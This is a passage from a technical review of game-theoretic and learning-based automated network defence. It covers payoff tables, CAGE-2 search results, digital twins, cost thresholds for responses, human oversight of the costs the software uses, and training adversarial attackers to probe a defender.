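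The example is a military network that plans routes for a drone. The attacker wants full control of the file server. He can start by abusing the file-transfer and remote-shell services or by exploiting a flaw in the secure-shell service, and either way he finishes by attacking the server's memory. The defender can restrict services, protect the memory, or change access permissions. Each cell in the payoff table gives the attacker's payoff and then the defender's.

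| | Restrict services | Protect memory | Change permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-transfer route | 4, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 3 |
| Secure-shell route | 3, 3 | 7, 5 | 6, 4 |

Changing permissions is never worthwhile, because protecting memory gives the defender one point more against either attack. The remaining choice is harder, since the game has three equilibria:

- The attacker uses the file-transfer route and the defender restricts services, for payoffs of 4 and 5.
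- The attacker uses the secure-shell route and the defender protects memory, for payoffs of 7 and 5.
- The attacker picks the file-transfer route two thirds of the time and the defender tosses a coin between restricting services and protecting memory, for average payoffs of 5 and 4.33.

Jhawar and colleagues suggest using the equilibria to find the best response to an attack in progress. But if the defender has identified the attacker's route, it can read the best response directly from that row of the table, without an equilibrium. If it hasn't, the three equilibria lead to different responses. A defender that restricts services because it expects the file-transfer route gets a payoff of only 3 if the attacker takes the other route.

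A cautious defender could adopt Zonouz's assumption and plan for the worst case. Restricting services a third of the time and protecting memory the rest of the time gives an average payoff of 4.33, whichever route the attacker takes. This calculation uses only the defender's payoffs, so people don't have to guess the attacker's.

Jhawar and colleagues call their payoffs arbitrary and leave setting realistic ones to others. They base the attacker's payoff on how much work he causes the defender. As a result, his highest payoff in the table, 7, comes when the defender has stopped him from taking over the server. The example shows how to turn a tree into a game, but its recommendations are no guide to defending a real file server.

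They also play a separate small game for each important resource and combine the results, because a single game for the whole network would soon become unmanageable.

### Why larger networks are so much harder

If each of n machines can be in one of k states, the network can be in kⁿ states. Twenty machines that are each healthy, compromised or offline have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible combinations of states, and each additional machine triples that number.

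The defender can't see which combination is the true one, so it needs a probability for each. Storing 3.5 billion probabilities at four bytes each would take about 14 gigabytes, which is manageable. Updating them is harder, because a straightforward Bayes update compares every possible old state with every possible new one, which is about 12 billion billion pairs at each step.

Zonouz had this problem too, since a tree with n leaves has 2ⁿ states. With the complete model, his engine could solve trees of up to 45 nodes in about two minutes. Looking only four steps ahead, it could handle 120 nodes in 30 seconds, and with a two-step limit, more than 900 in under 40 seconds. Beyond the limit, it relied on an estimate of how good each state was. A 900-node tree can describe a substantial network, but an attacker with a five-step plan might complete two or three steps before the engine detected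 the danger.

The engine also sped up its search considerably by planning from the single most likely state instead of the full set of probabilities. Under the independence assumption, this means treating every component with a more than 50% chance of compromise as compromised and every component below 50% as safe. This discards the uncertainty that the engine calculated from its alerts, so it treats a component at 51% the same as one at 99%.

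### Splitting the game into smaller ones

In his thesis, Hammar handles larger networks by recursive decomposition, which divides the game into subgames and then divides those again. If 20 machines with three states each were independent, the defender could solve 20 games with 60 states in total instead of one game with 3.5 billion states.

But machines are rarely that independent. Suppose an online shop needs both a web server and a database, and loses 10 for every hour that either or both are down. Two separate games would count a loss of 20 an hour when both are offline, so the software would isolate both less often than it should. Keeping all the machines behind one service in the same subgame avoids this error. Four services with five machines each would then need four games of 243 states, or 972 in total, still a tiny fraction of the number in the original game.

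This split works only if what happens in one service doesn't affect the others. A shared login server would violate this condition, since an attacker who controlled it could move between all four services. Engineers therefore have to know the dependencies between services before they can divide the game safely.

Hammar still uses an adaptive opponent here. He computes strategies for both the attacker and the defender with a version of fictitious play, seeking an equilibrium rather than just a good defence against one known attack.

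Another part of the thesis concerns services that run as several identical copies and can keep giving correct answers as long as most copies are healthy. Hammar splits the defence between a controller for each copy, which decides when to recover it, and a controller for the whole system, which decides how many copies to run. He implemented this on physical servers, with the copies running in containers.

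The two decisions can partly substitute for each other. Suppose the service fails once more than half its copies are compromised, and each copy is compromised with probability 0.1. The chance of failure is 2.8% with three copies and 0.9% with five. If the local controllers recovered copies quickly enough to halve the probability to 0.05, the chance of failure with three copies would be 0.7%. Faster recovery would protect the service slightly better than two extra copies, and the system-level controller could calculate this without tracking everything that happens inside each machine.

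Identical copies also tend to have the same flaws. An attacker with one working exploit might compromise all five almost as easily as a single copy, and adding copies would then help much less than these figures imply.

### Searching ahead in CAGE-2

Much of the recent work on choosing responses uses CAGE-2, a public simulation contest for automated defenders. Its network has 11 machines in three subnets. The attacker starts among the client machines, works his way through the enterprise subnet and tries to disrupt a server in the operational subnet. In each step the defender can choose a machine and do one of four things to it:

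- analyse it for signs of an intrusion;
- start a decoy service on it;
- remove malware, which works only if the attacker hasn't yet gained full control of the machine;
- restore it to a safe state, which works even against full control but interrupts the service.

The defender loses points for taking costly actions, for compromised machines and for disrupted services, so the best scores are closest to zero.

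Even a model of 11 machines has a huge number of states. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) distinguish seven levels of attacker access to each machine, which alone gives 7¹¹ combinations, or about 2 billion. Adding which services and decoys are running, and which of them the attacker has scanned, raises the total to about 10³⁹ states. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) gives more than 10⁴⁷ states and 145 possible actions. The totals can differ this much because researchers choose how much detail to include, and each extra detail multiplies the number of states.

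Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, avoid building the whole model. Their software plans afresh at every step, much as a chess program does:

1. It keeps a sample of possible network states. After each step it simulates what might have happened to each one, then favours those that fit the latest observations.
2. It builds a tree of possible future actions and observations. It leaves out actions that, according to a graph of cause and effect, can't improve the result.
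3. It simulates many continuations, adds up the costs of each and takes the first action of the best plan it has found.

To decide which branch to explore next, the search scores each one as

average result so far + c × √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits to this branch).

The first term favours actions that have worked well, and the second favours actions the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

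The pruning rules resemble an analyst's common sense. The search doesn't start a decoy that is already running. It doesn't restore a machine it estimates to be clean or remove malware from it, and it doesn't analyse a machine it estimates to be compromised or set up a decoy there. These rules shrink the search tree by around 90–95%.

Hammar and colleagues compared the method with an unpruned version of the same search and with Cardiff, the top entry on the contest's leaderboard. Cardiff uses reinforcement learning and trained for about 33 hours. The search methods needed no training but took up to 30 seconds to choose each action. The table gives average scores over 100 steps, from runs with three random seeds, when the search methods had the full 30 seconds per action.

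| Test | Cardiff | Search with pruning | Search without pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker heads straight for the operational subnet | −13.69 | −13.32 | −29.51 |
| Attacker takes over each subnet in turn | −17.16 | −16.05 | −44.27 |
| Direct attacker, rearranged network | −429 | −13.32 | −29.51 |

Pruning clearly helped, since the search scored less than half as well without it. The evidence that the search beats Cardiff on the original network is much weaker. Cardiff's score against the slower attacker had a standard deviation of 4.41, about four times the difference between the two methods, and Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences they report are not statistically significant.

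Cardiff's collapse on the rearranged network is the most important result for anyone hoping to use such a system. Companies add and move machines all the time, and a defender that had memorised one layout could become dangerous even if the attacks stayed the same. The search methods' means and standard deviations on the rearranged network are suspicious because they match those on the original network to the second decimal. Either the rearrangement made no difference to the search, or the figures did not come from fresh runs.

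In a further test, the attacker was picked at random from the two, so that the defender would have to work out which one it faced. For both search methods, the reported score is exactly the average of the scores against each attacker separately. These results are therefore little evidence of how well the search works when the defender doesn't know which attacker it faces.

Planning at each step also takes time. Cardiff picks an action in about a ten-thousandth of a second. When limited to one second per step, the pruned search scored −17.42 against the direct attacker, clearly worse than Cardiff, and it needed about five seconds to match Cardiff's score. The simulated attacker waits during planning, but a real one would not. Zonouz's test with two attacks per response suggests what could happen to a planner designed on the assumption that the attacker will wait.

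### The best plan against a scripted attacker

Hammar and colleagues describe their strategy as provably optimal, but the proof assumes unlimited search time, an unlimited sample of possible states and exact pruning. Exact pruning is too hard to compute, so the software approximates it using a simple base strategy, which an expert may write. The approximation is guaranteed to be exact if the base strategy is already optimal, but then there would be little need to search. The proof supports the general approach but doesn't guarantee the scores in the table.

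"Optimal" also means optimal only against the two attackers in the contest. Both follow fixed scripts and don't adjust to the defender's strategy, so CAGE-2 is a planning problem with hidden information. A solution is the best plan against those scripts and need not be part of an equilibrium. An attacker who noticed where the defender usually placed its decoys could go around them. The scores don't show how much damage that attacker would do, and the exploitability of these strategies remains unmeasured.

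Compared with the stopping game, CAGE-2 gives the defender a real choice of actions but removes the adaptive attacker.

Later CAGE-2 work has mostly improved the planning. More than 35 methods now exist for the contest. Le and Stadler combined reinforcement learning with a continually updated sample of possible network states, and report a better strategy than Cardiff's after fewer training episodes. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* also reports a testbed experiment in which its method recovered from attacks more effectively than a fixed recovery schedule, and adapted faster to system changes than strategies learned with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

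*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a later contest, in which a team of automated defenders protects an enterprise network. The defenders lose points when simulated users lose work or can't reach services, and when the attacker completes a disruptive action. The attacker still follows a script. The contest software doesn't record, step by step, what each defender requested, what the simulator did and what was true on the network, so the auditors built a tool that does.

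*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* reproduced the published scores of the two reference defenders, then ran both on 100 paired episodes against the standard attacker and a new one that concentrated on disruption. The reproduction is good evidence that the published scores are accurate, but it doesn't establish that a higher-scoring defender would protect a company better. Nobody can train a defender against live intrusions on a working company's network, so the evidence for such defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small emulated testbeds, as the paper points out.

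A company's own records wouldn't be enough either. Hammar and colleagues prove that, in their model of CAGE-2, a defender can't determine the effect of a response from observations alone. The defender also needs either a model of the network or controlled experiments. Years of logs might show that an attacker left after the team restored a server, but the attacker might have left anyway.

### Who decides what the software may do

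Within these simulations, software can do most of the choosing among known responses. It picks both the machine and the action, weighs the disruption a response would cause against the damage from the attack, and plans several moves ahead. Many companies have thousands of machines, but CAGE-2 has only 11 and Zonouz's grid example has 12 components. He used larger trees only to test how fast the engine could compute an answer, not whether the answer was good.

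An automated system can also choose only from the actions that people have listed. Experts draw the trees for Zonouz's engine and attach the responses to them. They can reuse the tree for a common asset such as a database server, but they have to design a separate network-level tree for each network. Jhawar and colleagues start from a tree that already contains the possible defences, and the designers of CAGE-2 set its four types of action in advance.

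In the accounts clerk's case, a CAGE-2 defender could analyse the workstation, restore it and set up a decoy on the file server. It couldn't revoke the clerk's account, because the contest has no such action. The attacker's password would still work, so they could log in again after the restoration. An analyst would quickly notice and fix this, but the software would probably keep restoring the workstation.

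Engineers could extend the list with account revocation, traffic blocking and any other action an analyst might want. But each new action applies to many machines or accounts and adds branches at every step of the search, so engineers also have a computational reason to keep the list short.

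## Supplying the network model and the costs

An equilibrium computation takes a model of the network and a set of payoffs as inputs, and it cannot check whether either is accurate. If the model understates how many alerts a harmless backup sets off, or the payoffs undervalue the payroll server, the algorithm still returns a strategy, but one that is optimal for those inputs rather than for the organisation. People have to supply both inputs and keep them up to date.

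### Building and measuring a digital twin

Hammar gets his model by measuring a digital twin instead of the live network. Engineers copy the relevant machines as containers, which package a program with the code and settings it needs, and join them with virtual links. They then add artificial clients and scripted attackers like those in the 31-device test. Monitoring software on the containers collects thousands of measurements at each time step.

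Because the twin runs the same software as the real network, it can reveal problems that a simulator would miss, such as a response that fails because a server is short of memory. Other parts of the twin are educated guesses. In Hammar's twins, outside clients have 100-megabit-per-second connections that lose 0.1% of packets, and he bases such figures on measurements other researchers published between 1963 and 2002.

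The engineers stage attacks and responses on the twin and count the alerts at each step. Suppose they see a high count in 100 of 1,000 steps without an intrusion and in 600 of 1,000 steps with one. The estimated probabilities are then 0.1 and 0.6, which are the figures that raised the defender's belief from 0.10 to 0.40 in the earlier example. In practice, a fitting algorithm estimates a probability for every possible count. The artificial clients matter because the number of alerts on Hammar's testbed rose and fell with the number of clients. If the distribution were measured only when few clients were active, the defender would mistake ordinary busy periods for attacks.

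Engineers train the strategy in a simulator that draws alerts from these distributions, because running commands on real systems is too slow. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained their defenders on 2 million simulated steps. Each step takes 30 seconds on their test network, so the same training there would have taken almost two years. After training, engineers run the strategy on the twin. If it does much worse there than in the simulator, they correct the simulator and train again.

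This loop doesn't check the twin against the real network. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026), a paper on software that attacks networks to test them, points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure how faithfully such an environment reproduces a real network. It also says that a high-fidelity replica of every target network is prohibitively expensive.

### When the network changes

Suppose a software update makes harmless activity noisier, so that the probability of a high alert count in quiet periods rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If the defender's model still uses the old figure, the defender will calculate a belief of 0.80 after two high counts, when the correct belief is 0.50. This error may lead it to cut off a service, even though the algorithm and the payoffs are the same as before.

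How much work a change causes depends on which part of the model it affects.

| Change | What becomes outdated | What people have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Software or detector update | Alert distributions | Update the twin, measure again, refit and retrain |
| Different client traffic | Mainly the distribution for quiet periods | Adjust the artificial clients, measure again, refit and retrain |
| Machine added or removed | The twin and the lists of states and actions | Rebuild part of the twin, measure again and usually retrain |
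| New business priorities | Payoffs | Set new costs, then retrain or replan |

Nyberg and colleagues avoided some of the retraining by representing the network as a database of facts about types of asset and how they are related. Their defender learns what to do about a server with a suspicious login instead of what to do about machine 14, so machines can be added or removed. When the researchers removed machines at random from a list of three, no defender's score changed significantly. This was a fairly easy test, since none of the three was on the direct attacker's route.

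*ARENA* (2026), a paper on defenders built on language models, warns that a defender trained on one log format can miss the same attack when it is logged in another.

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) trains the defender directly on an emulated network of eight machines rather than in a separate simulator. The defender continually updates its own model of the network and practises inside that model between real actions. After three days of training on one graphics processor, it lost about half as much per episode as two standard learning algorithms given the same amount of computation. But a defender that learns this way has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad, and on a company's own network the users would suffer the consequences.

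An outdated twin becomes more dangerous if the software relies on it during an attack. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes that industrial plants use a twin to certify automated countermeasures as safe before they reach the physical equipment. If engineers have replaced a pump without updating the twin, the certificate applies to the old pump.

### How close the tests have come to live networks

Hammar's 2024 review of the field found that nearly all game-theoretic work on security response was simulation studies. Systems with optimality guarantees had been validated only analytically or in simulation. Zonouz's engine was one of the few tested on an emulated network. Hammar set out to close this gap, but his own tests, including the one with 31 devices, also used emulated networks.

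The newer tests are more realistic, but they still weren't run on live networks. Du and Kiekintveld use "operational networks" to mean emulated networks that run real software, without real attackers or users. Nyberg and colleagues used 37 virtual machines on a cyber range, a facility for security exercises, run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The comparable experiments they found all had fewer than ten hosts. Neither study computes an equilibrium, and both use automated attackers that don't learn from the defence. Companies may have tried game-theoretic defenders on production networks without publishing the results, so the lack of published trials is weak evidence that nobody has.

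Strategies trained in a simulator perform much worse even on an emulated network. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early test of CybORG, the simulator behind CAGE-2, in which such strategies succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulated network.

In the Swedish experiment, an automated attacker had two hours to work through the network, and every 30 seconds the defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from the other subnets or wait. The attacker either took the fastest route to a payroll machine or explored more randomly. The table shows the average total cost of an episode with simulated users at work, counting attack damage and disruption, so lower is better.

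| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every recognised attack step | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained without detector errors | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained with detector errors | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender and did about as well as the human operators. Only five people took part, three against the direct attacker and two against the other attacker, so their averages are rough. Still, the gap between the people and the software is large, and Nyberg and colleagues attribute it mainly to false alarms.

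The model understated how often false alarms occur. One defender that trained in a simulator with no detector errors shut down far too much. The better defender trained with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each type of attack step, but the rate on the test network averaged 3.3% when users were present. Training with a higher error rate might have made it more cautious, but someone would have had to measure the rate first.

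### The price of a needless response

Even a perfect model would not tell the software how sure it should be before it acts. Let b be the belief that an intrusion is under way and C the cost of a needless response. Let B be the benefit of a needed response, which is the damage it averts minus the disruption it causes. Compared with doing nothing, responding gains B with probability b and loses C with probability 1 − b. It is worthwhile when

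bB > (1 − b)C, which simplifies to b > C/(C + B).

If B is 90 and C is 10, the software should respond once its belief exceeds 0.10. If C is 90 instead, the threshold is 0.50. Two organisations that receive the same alerts from the same detector could therefore both be right, even if one isolates a server and the other leaves it running.

Only the ratio of the two numbers matters, so people don't have to express either in money. They can instead say how many needless shutdowns they would accept for each needed one. An answer of nine gives a threshold of 0.10, and an answer of one gives 0.50. The rule leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which is why the threshold in the stopping game can be higher for an action that uses up the defender's last move.

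A wrong cost estimate does the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous. In the triage example, one alert gave a 1% chance of an attack, and a second independent detector raised it to 91%. Thresholds of 0.10 and 0.50 lead to the same decisions at both beliefs. But if the belief is 0.20 and someone has entered 10 for a needless response that really costs 90, the software responds, which on average loses 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 90 = 54 more than not responding. If that person had entered 80, the threshold would be 0.47 instead of 0.50, and no single decision would lose more than about 5 on average, so rough estimates are good enough provided they aren't wrong by a large factor.

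### Who can price a hospital outage

Suppose a detector suspects that someone is copying patient records from a hospital server that also holds the medication charts. Isolating the server would stop the theft but force the wards to use paper charts. A ward manager can judge how long paper is safe, and a lawyer can estimate how much a leak would harm the hospital and its patients, but the security analyst probably knows neither. The hospital's leadership should decide how many hours of paper charts are as bad as one leaked database, because that is a judgement about patients. The answer may well differ between a quiet night and a morning with a full emergency department.

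The software needs a number even if no one has had that discussion. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) describes a planner from MITRE, a US research organisation, that takes its preferences from users. In the paper's four-machine example, the defender loses 800 if the attacker reaches a target and 30 for resetting one of the machines on the way. Booker and Musman say they chose such values "somewhat arbitrarily", which is reasonable for a demonstration. But if a reset would certainly prevent an otherwise certain loss of 800, the one-step rule recommends it at a belief of just under 4%. If they had set the loss from a reset at 300, the threshold would have been nearly 38%.

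Booker and Musman also describe a more systematic way to get the numbers. A mission-impact model records which activities depend on which computers, then translates an incident into lost function, money, reputation or lives. It groups attacks by six effects, such as interrupting a service or intercepting data, so experts don't have to assess thousands of exploits individually. Users can also specify standard procedures and initial beliefs. This approach should make the questions easier for a ward manager to answer, but the model cannot determine how to weigh lives against money.

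Rating scales can hide the exchange rate between security and availability. For the Swedish test, an outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A compromised machine cost the defender the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings at every step. Shutting a machine down cost its availability rating, and isolating it cost half of that. The formula treats a 4 for confidentiality as equal to a 4 for availability, although someone rating each on its own scale may not have meant them to be equal.

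These ratings help explain why doing nothing scored so well. Against the direct attacker, with users present, the better trained defender averted about 1,230 of attack damage but caused 4,157 of disruption. Nyberg and colleagues say that attack damage would have to count roughly 30% more for any of the automated defenders to be worth using against this attacker. Their average scores support a figure of about 25% with no users on the network, but with users the damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much. The ratings were only part of the problem, since human operators with the same ratings averted about 9,070 of damage for 1,069 of disruption against the exploring attacker.

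More detailed penalties don't necessarily produce better defenders. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared the usual list of penalties with much simpler goals. In a version of CAGE-2, one group of defenders trained on the contest's standard penalties, including one for restoring machines. Another group earned a point for each step in which the network had no compromised machines and the attacker stayed in the user subnet. The second group had slightly fewer compromised machines on average (1.29 against 1.41) and restored machines less often, even though it wasn't penalised for restoring them.

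Defenders trained on the simpler goal, however, let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard penalties. In the worst 5% of cases, they also had more compromised machines, 3.11 against 2.02. Bates and colleagues describe the increase in server disruption as slight, and it would be for some organisations, but the standard penalties would look much better if the server ran a hospital's ventilators.

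### Changing priorities after training

Priorities can also change during an incident, when nobody has time to retrain a defender. Booker and Musman's planner can handle this in principle because it makes a new plan at each step. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust a defender's choices as it runs without changing the fixed strategy it has already learned.

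Their method adds a second strategy that scores each action by how much it protects a chosen priority, which is confidentiality, integrity or availability, on a few critical servers. It then blends the two:

probability of an action = (1 − α) × probability under the trained strategy + α × probability under the priority strategy.

Suppose the trained strategy would restore the operational server with probability 0.7 and the database with probability 0.1, while the priority strategy gives 0.1 and 0.6. With α at 0.5, the blended probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35. An operator could change α without retraining. In the adaptive version, a simple rule instead sets α to 1 when the defender sees that an attacker has hit a server relevant to the priority, and to 0 otherwise.

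Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on simulated CAGE-2 networks with 16 to 61 machines. They removed the critical servers from the trained defender's payoffs, so it gained nothing by protecting them. The table shows results against an attacker that targeted those servers. Scores closer to zero and lower damage indexes are better. The damage index combines harm to all three priorities.

| Machines and priority | Score, monitoring only | Score, trained | Score, adaptive | Damage, trained | Damage, adaptive |
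|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, confidentiality | −3,199 | −588 | −970 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 16, availability | −3,199 | −588 | −1,842 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 61, confidentiality | −9,248 | −2,358 | −4,332 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 61, availability | −9,248 | −2,358 | −17,074 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The method protected the critical servers, but how much this worsened the defender's score depended heavily on the priority. For confidentiality on the small network, the method more than halved the damage index, and the defender still scored far better than one that only watched. For availability, the defender scored almost twice as badly as one that took no action on the largest network, and about a third worse on the network with 46 machines. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that availability is harder to protect because it involves all three types of critical server, and the largest network has twelve of them. An operator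 who selected "availability" in a crisis would see nothing in the setting to indicate that the defender could score worse than if it took no action.

The adaptive rule also switches late, only after an attacker has hit a relevant server. In most tests against this attacker, it did only slightly better than leaving α at 0.5 throughout. Building the priorities into training worked better on the small network, where it cut the damage index for confidentiality to 0.27 with a score of −723. On the largest network, defenders trained this way mostly ignored the priorities. Adjusting a finished strategy therefore seems most useful for larger networks, as long as someone first checks how much the new priority worsens results elsewhere.

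### Whether setting costs counts as oversight

The person who sets the costs is arguably already overseeing the software, before it acts. A threshold applies to every decision, at any hour, and is more consistent than a tired analyst. A hospital board can also debate it with the ward manager and the lawyer. If people agree to accept nine needless isolations for each one that is needed, approving each isolation separately may add little.

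But setting a cost gives less control over the defender's behaviour than it appears to. In the zero-sum inspection game, the manager who disliked downtime refused some of the software's requests. Suppose she instead doubles the cost of an inspection from 1 to 2. The threshold C/(C + B) rises from 0.10 to 0.20, but the attacker responds by attacking on 20% of nights instead of 10%, which leaves the defender as willing to inspect as before. At the new equilibrium, downtime is unchanged because the defender still inspects on 60% of nights. That rate depends only on the value of catching an attack and the damage from missing one. If the manager wants fewer inspections, she has to limit them directly and accept more risk.

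Costs also cannot correct a defender's mistaken belief. In the Swedish test, an outside party supplied the trained defenders' costs, but they still shut down too much because they mistook ordinary work for an attack. A person approving each shutdown might have noticed the mistake, as the human operators generally did. Whoever sets the costs also has to do so in advance for typical cases, without knowing that payroll is late tonight or that a ward has no paper charts.

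Setting costs can replace some approvals only if the people who set them see how those costs affect what the software does. Before a hospital's leadership accepts a threshold, engineers could run the strategy on the twin and report how often it would have taken the medication charts offline in a month without an attack. The leadership may find that figure much easier to judge than a ratio of 9 to 1. Someone then has to compare the figure with what happens on the wards, and have the authority to change the threshold or switch the software off.

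## Attackers who do not behave as the model assumes

A network model also has to specify what the attacker can do. This part of the model usually has the least evidence behind it, because an organisation can measure its own alerts but has to guess at an intruder's tools and aims. An equilibrium strategy protects the defender against only some wrong guesses.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a zero-sum game, let u(d, a) be the defender's average payoff when it plays strategy d and the attacker plays strategy a. An equilibrium strategy d* comes with a value v such that

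u(d*, a) ≥ v for every attacker strategy a in the model,

and no other defender strategy guarantees more. The value is a floor under the defender's average payoff. In the zero-sum inspection game it is −0.6, which the defender secures by inspecting on 60% of nights.

The floor is an average, so the defender still loses 6 on any night when it misses an attack. An approximate equilibrium also gives a slightly lower floor. If the computed pair of strategies has an exploitability of 0.2, the floor is at most 0.2 below v.

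Outside zero-sum games, playing a Nash equilibrium strategy doesn't necessarily guarantee the defender the equilibrium payoff. In the earlier example, the defender inspects on 40% of nights, which makes attacking and lying low equally good for the thief. If the thief attacked every night, he would do no worse, but the defender's average loss would rise from 0.6 to 2.4.

The most important condition is that the attacker's strategy has to be in the model. Suppose the zero-sum attacker can also copy the same files from a backup server, where an inspection of the file server won't reveal him. The defender's payoffs are then:

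| | Attacks file server | Lies low | Copies files from backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects file server | 3 | −1 | −7 |
| Does not inspect | −6 | 0 | −6 |

A defender whose model omits the third column still inspects on 60% of nights. It now loses an average of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6 a night, eleven times its supposedly guaranteed maximum.

### Training a new attacker against the defender

Engineers can search for missing attacks by freezing a trained defender and training a new attacker whose only aim is to beat it. If the new attacker does much better than the old ones, the defender has a weakness. Retraining the defender against this one attacker may simply open up another weakness, so double-oracle methods keep every strategy they find:

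1. Start with a few strategies for each side, play every pair in a simulator, and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the table, which gives each side a mixture of its strategies.
3. Train a new attacker against the defender's mixture and a new defender against the attacker's mixture.
4. If either improves on the equilibrium payoff, add it to the table, play the missing pairs and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

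In the inspection game, a new attacker trained against the 60% defender would discover the backup server. With that attack added to the game, the defender's best available strategy is never to inspect, and it loses 6 a night. A new defender might then learn to inspect both servers. If we suppose that this loses the defender 2 each time and catches either attack, then at the next equilibrium the defender inspects both servers on 60% of nights and loses 1.2 on average. This is twice the original loss, but the new floor covers both routes.

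Policy space response oracles is a version of the double-oracle procedure that uses reinforcement learning to train new strategies. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains that the double-oracle procedure reaches a Nash equilibrium of the full game if each new strategy is an exact best response. Finding an exact best response is intractable in a large network game, so the method uses approximate ones and may stop too early.

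One difficulty is the number of possible actions. In *CyGym* (2025), a player can act on any subset of the devices in a single step, which gives more than a million choices for 20 devices. Its algorithm learns to estimate the value of actions and uses the estimates to search through promising combinations. Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation. *Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (2025) notes that every new strategy has to be trained, stored and played against the others. With 20 strategies on each side there are 400 pairs to simulate, and adding one more to each side adds 41. *PoolFlip* (2025) uses the method to train defenders against evolving attackers, but its setting is more abstract and based on a game that leaves out the network.

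In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) applied the double-oracle approach to defenders trained with deep reinforcement learning. They added an extra reward for progress to speed up training. In the standard form of this technique, each state s has a number Φ(s), and moving from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole game the extras cancel out, apart from a constant set by the starting state, so they don't change which strategy is best. Palmer and colleagues also let several learning algorithms produce responses in each round, so one analysis could compare different kinds of defender.

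Miles, one of the co-authors, had already published some results from a multiple-response method developed at BAE Systems, a British defence company. The research poster *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) measures exploitability as the extra payoff the attacker gets by switching from its current methods to the best new ones that training can find. This measure does not include the defender's gain.

| Simulator | How the new attacker learned | Exploitability before | Exploitability after |
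|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-2 | Deep reinforcement learning | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The starting figure for CAGE-2 looks large compared with the result for Cardiff, the leading contest entry, which lost only about 14 to 17 points per 100 steps against the scripted attackers. The poster does not give the length of its own episodes, however, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. A defender can apparently do well against scripted attackers and still be very vulnerable to an attacker trained to beat it.

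The final figure of −12.50 can't be the true exploitability, which is never negative because an attacker who finds nothing better can keep his current strategy and gain zero. It means that the newly trained attacker did worse than the existing ones. The poster describes this as the desired outcome, and it is good for the defender, but a longer search or another algorithm might have found a better attack. In PrimAITE, the attacker's gain fell by 81% but didn't disappear.

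Even a perfect search covers only the actions in the simulator. If the engineers have left out the backup server, an attacker trained there cannot learn to attack it. In a related project on Miles's poster, trained attackers could discover devices, look for their vulnerabilities and exploit them. An attacker limited to these actions cannot learn to phone the help desk and ask for a password reset.

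### Changing the model during an attack

Double-oracle training happens before the defender enters service, and Miles warns that a defender on deployed military equipment may have little opportunity for retraining. Another approach lets the defender revise its model as it observes the attack.

*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, so many organisations prepared for extortion. NotPetya was built to destroy data, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

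Their method, conjectural online learning, also forms part of Hammar's thesis. The defender starts with a list of candidate models, called conjectures, and a probability for each. The true model need not be on the list. In the main version of the game, the attacker can try to compromise one more server at each step, and the defender can either wait or recover all the servers, which interrupts service. At each step the defender does the following:

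1. It reads the latest alerts and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate model. It does the same for its guesses about how many steps ahead the attacker plans.
2. It draws one model and one guess at random according to those probabilities.
3. It updates its belief about how many servers are compromised and predicts the attacker's strategy.
4. It searches a few steps ahead, uses a simple base strategy to estimate the costs after that, and takes the first action of the best plan.

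In step 4 the defender acts as if the model it has drawn were true. Hammar and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, which is how far the cost can be from the best possible cost against the predicted attacker:

error after looking ℓ steps ahead ≤ 2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ) × error of the base strategy.

The bound assumes that the drawn model correctly predicts the next ℓ steps. It is also loose, since with a discount factor γ of 0.9 the multiplier only drops below 1 at 29 steps. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps. The formula shows why looking further ahead helps, but gives little assurance about a defender that looks ahead two or three steps.

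### Settling on a wrong model

A defender can become almost certain of a wrong model. In the earlier example, a high alert count had a probability of 0.6 during an intrusion and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose a new intruder uses quieter tools, which produce a high count with probability 0.3. The defender considers only a noisy intruder, with a probability of 0.6, and a silent one, with a probability of 0.1, the same as for harmless activity. For simplicity, suppose investigators later tell the defender which 100 steps belonged to the intrusion, and 30 of those had high counts.

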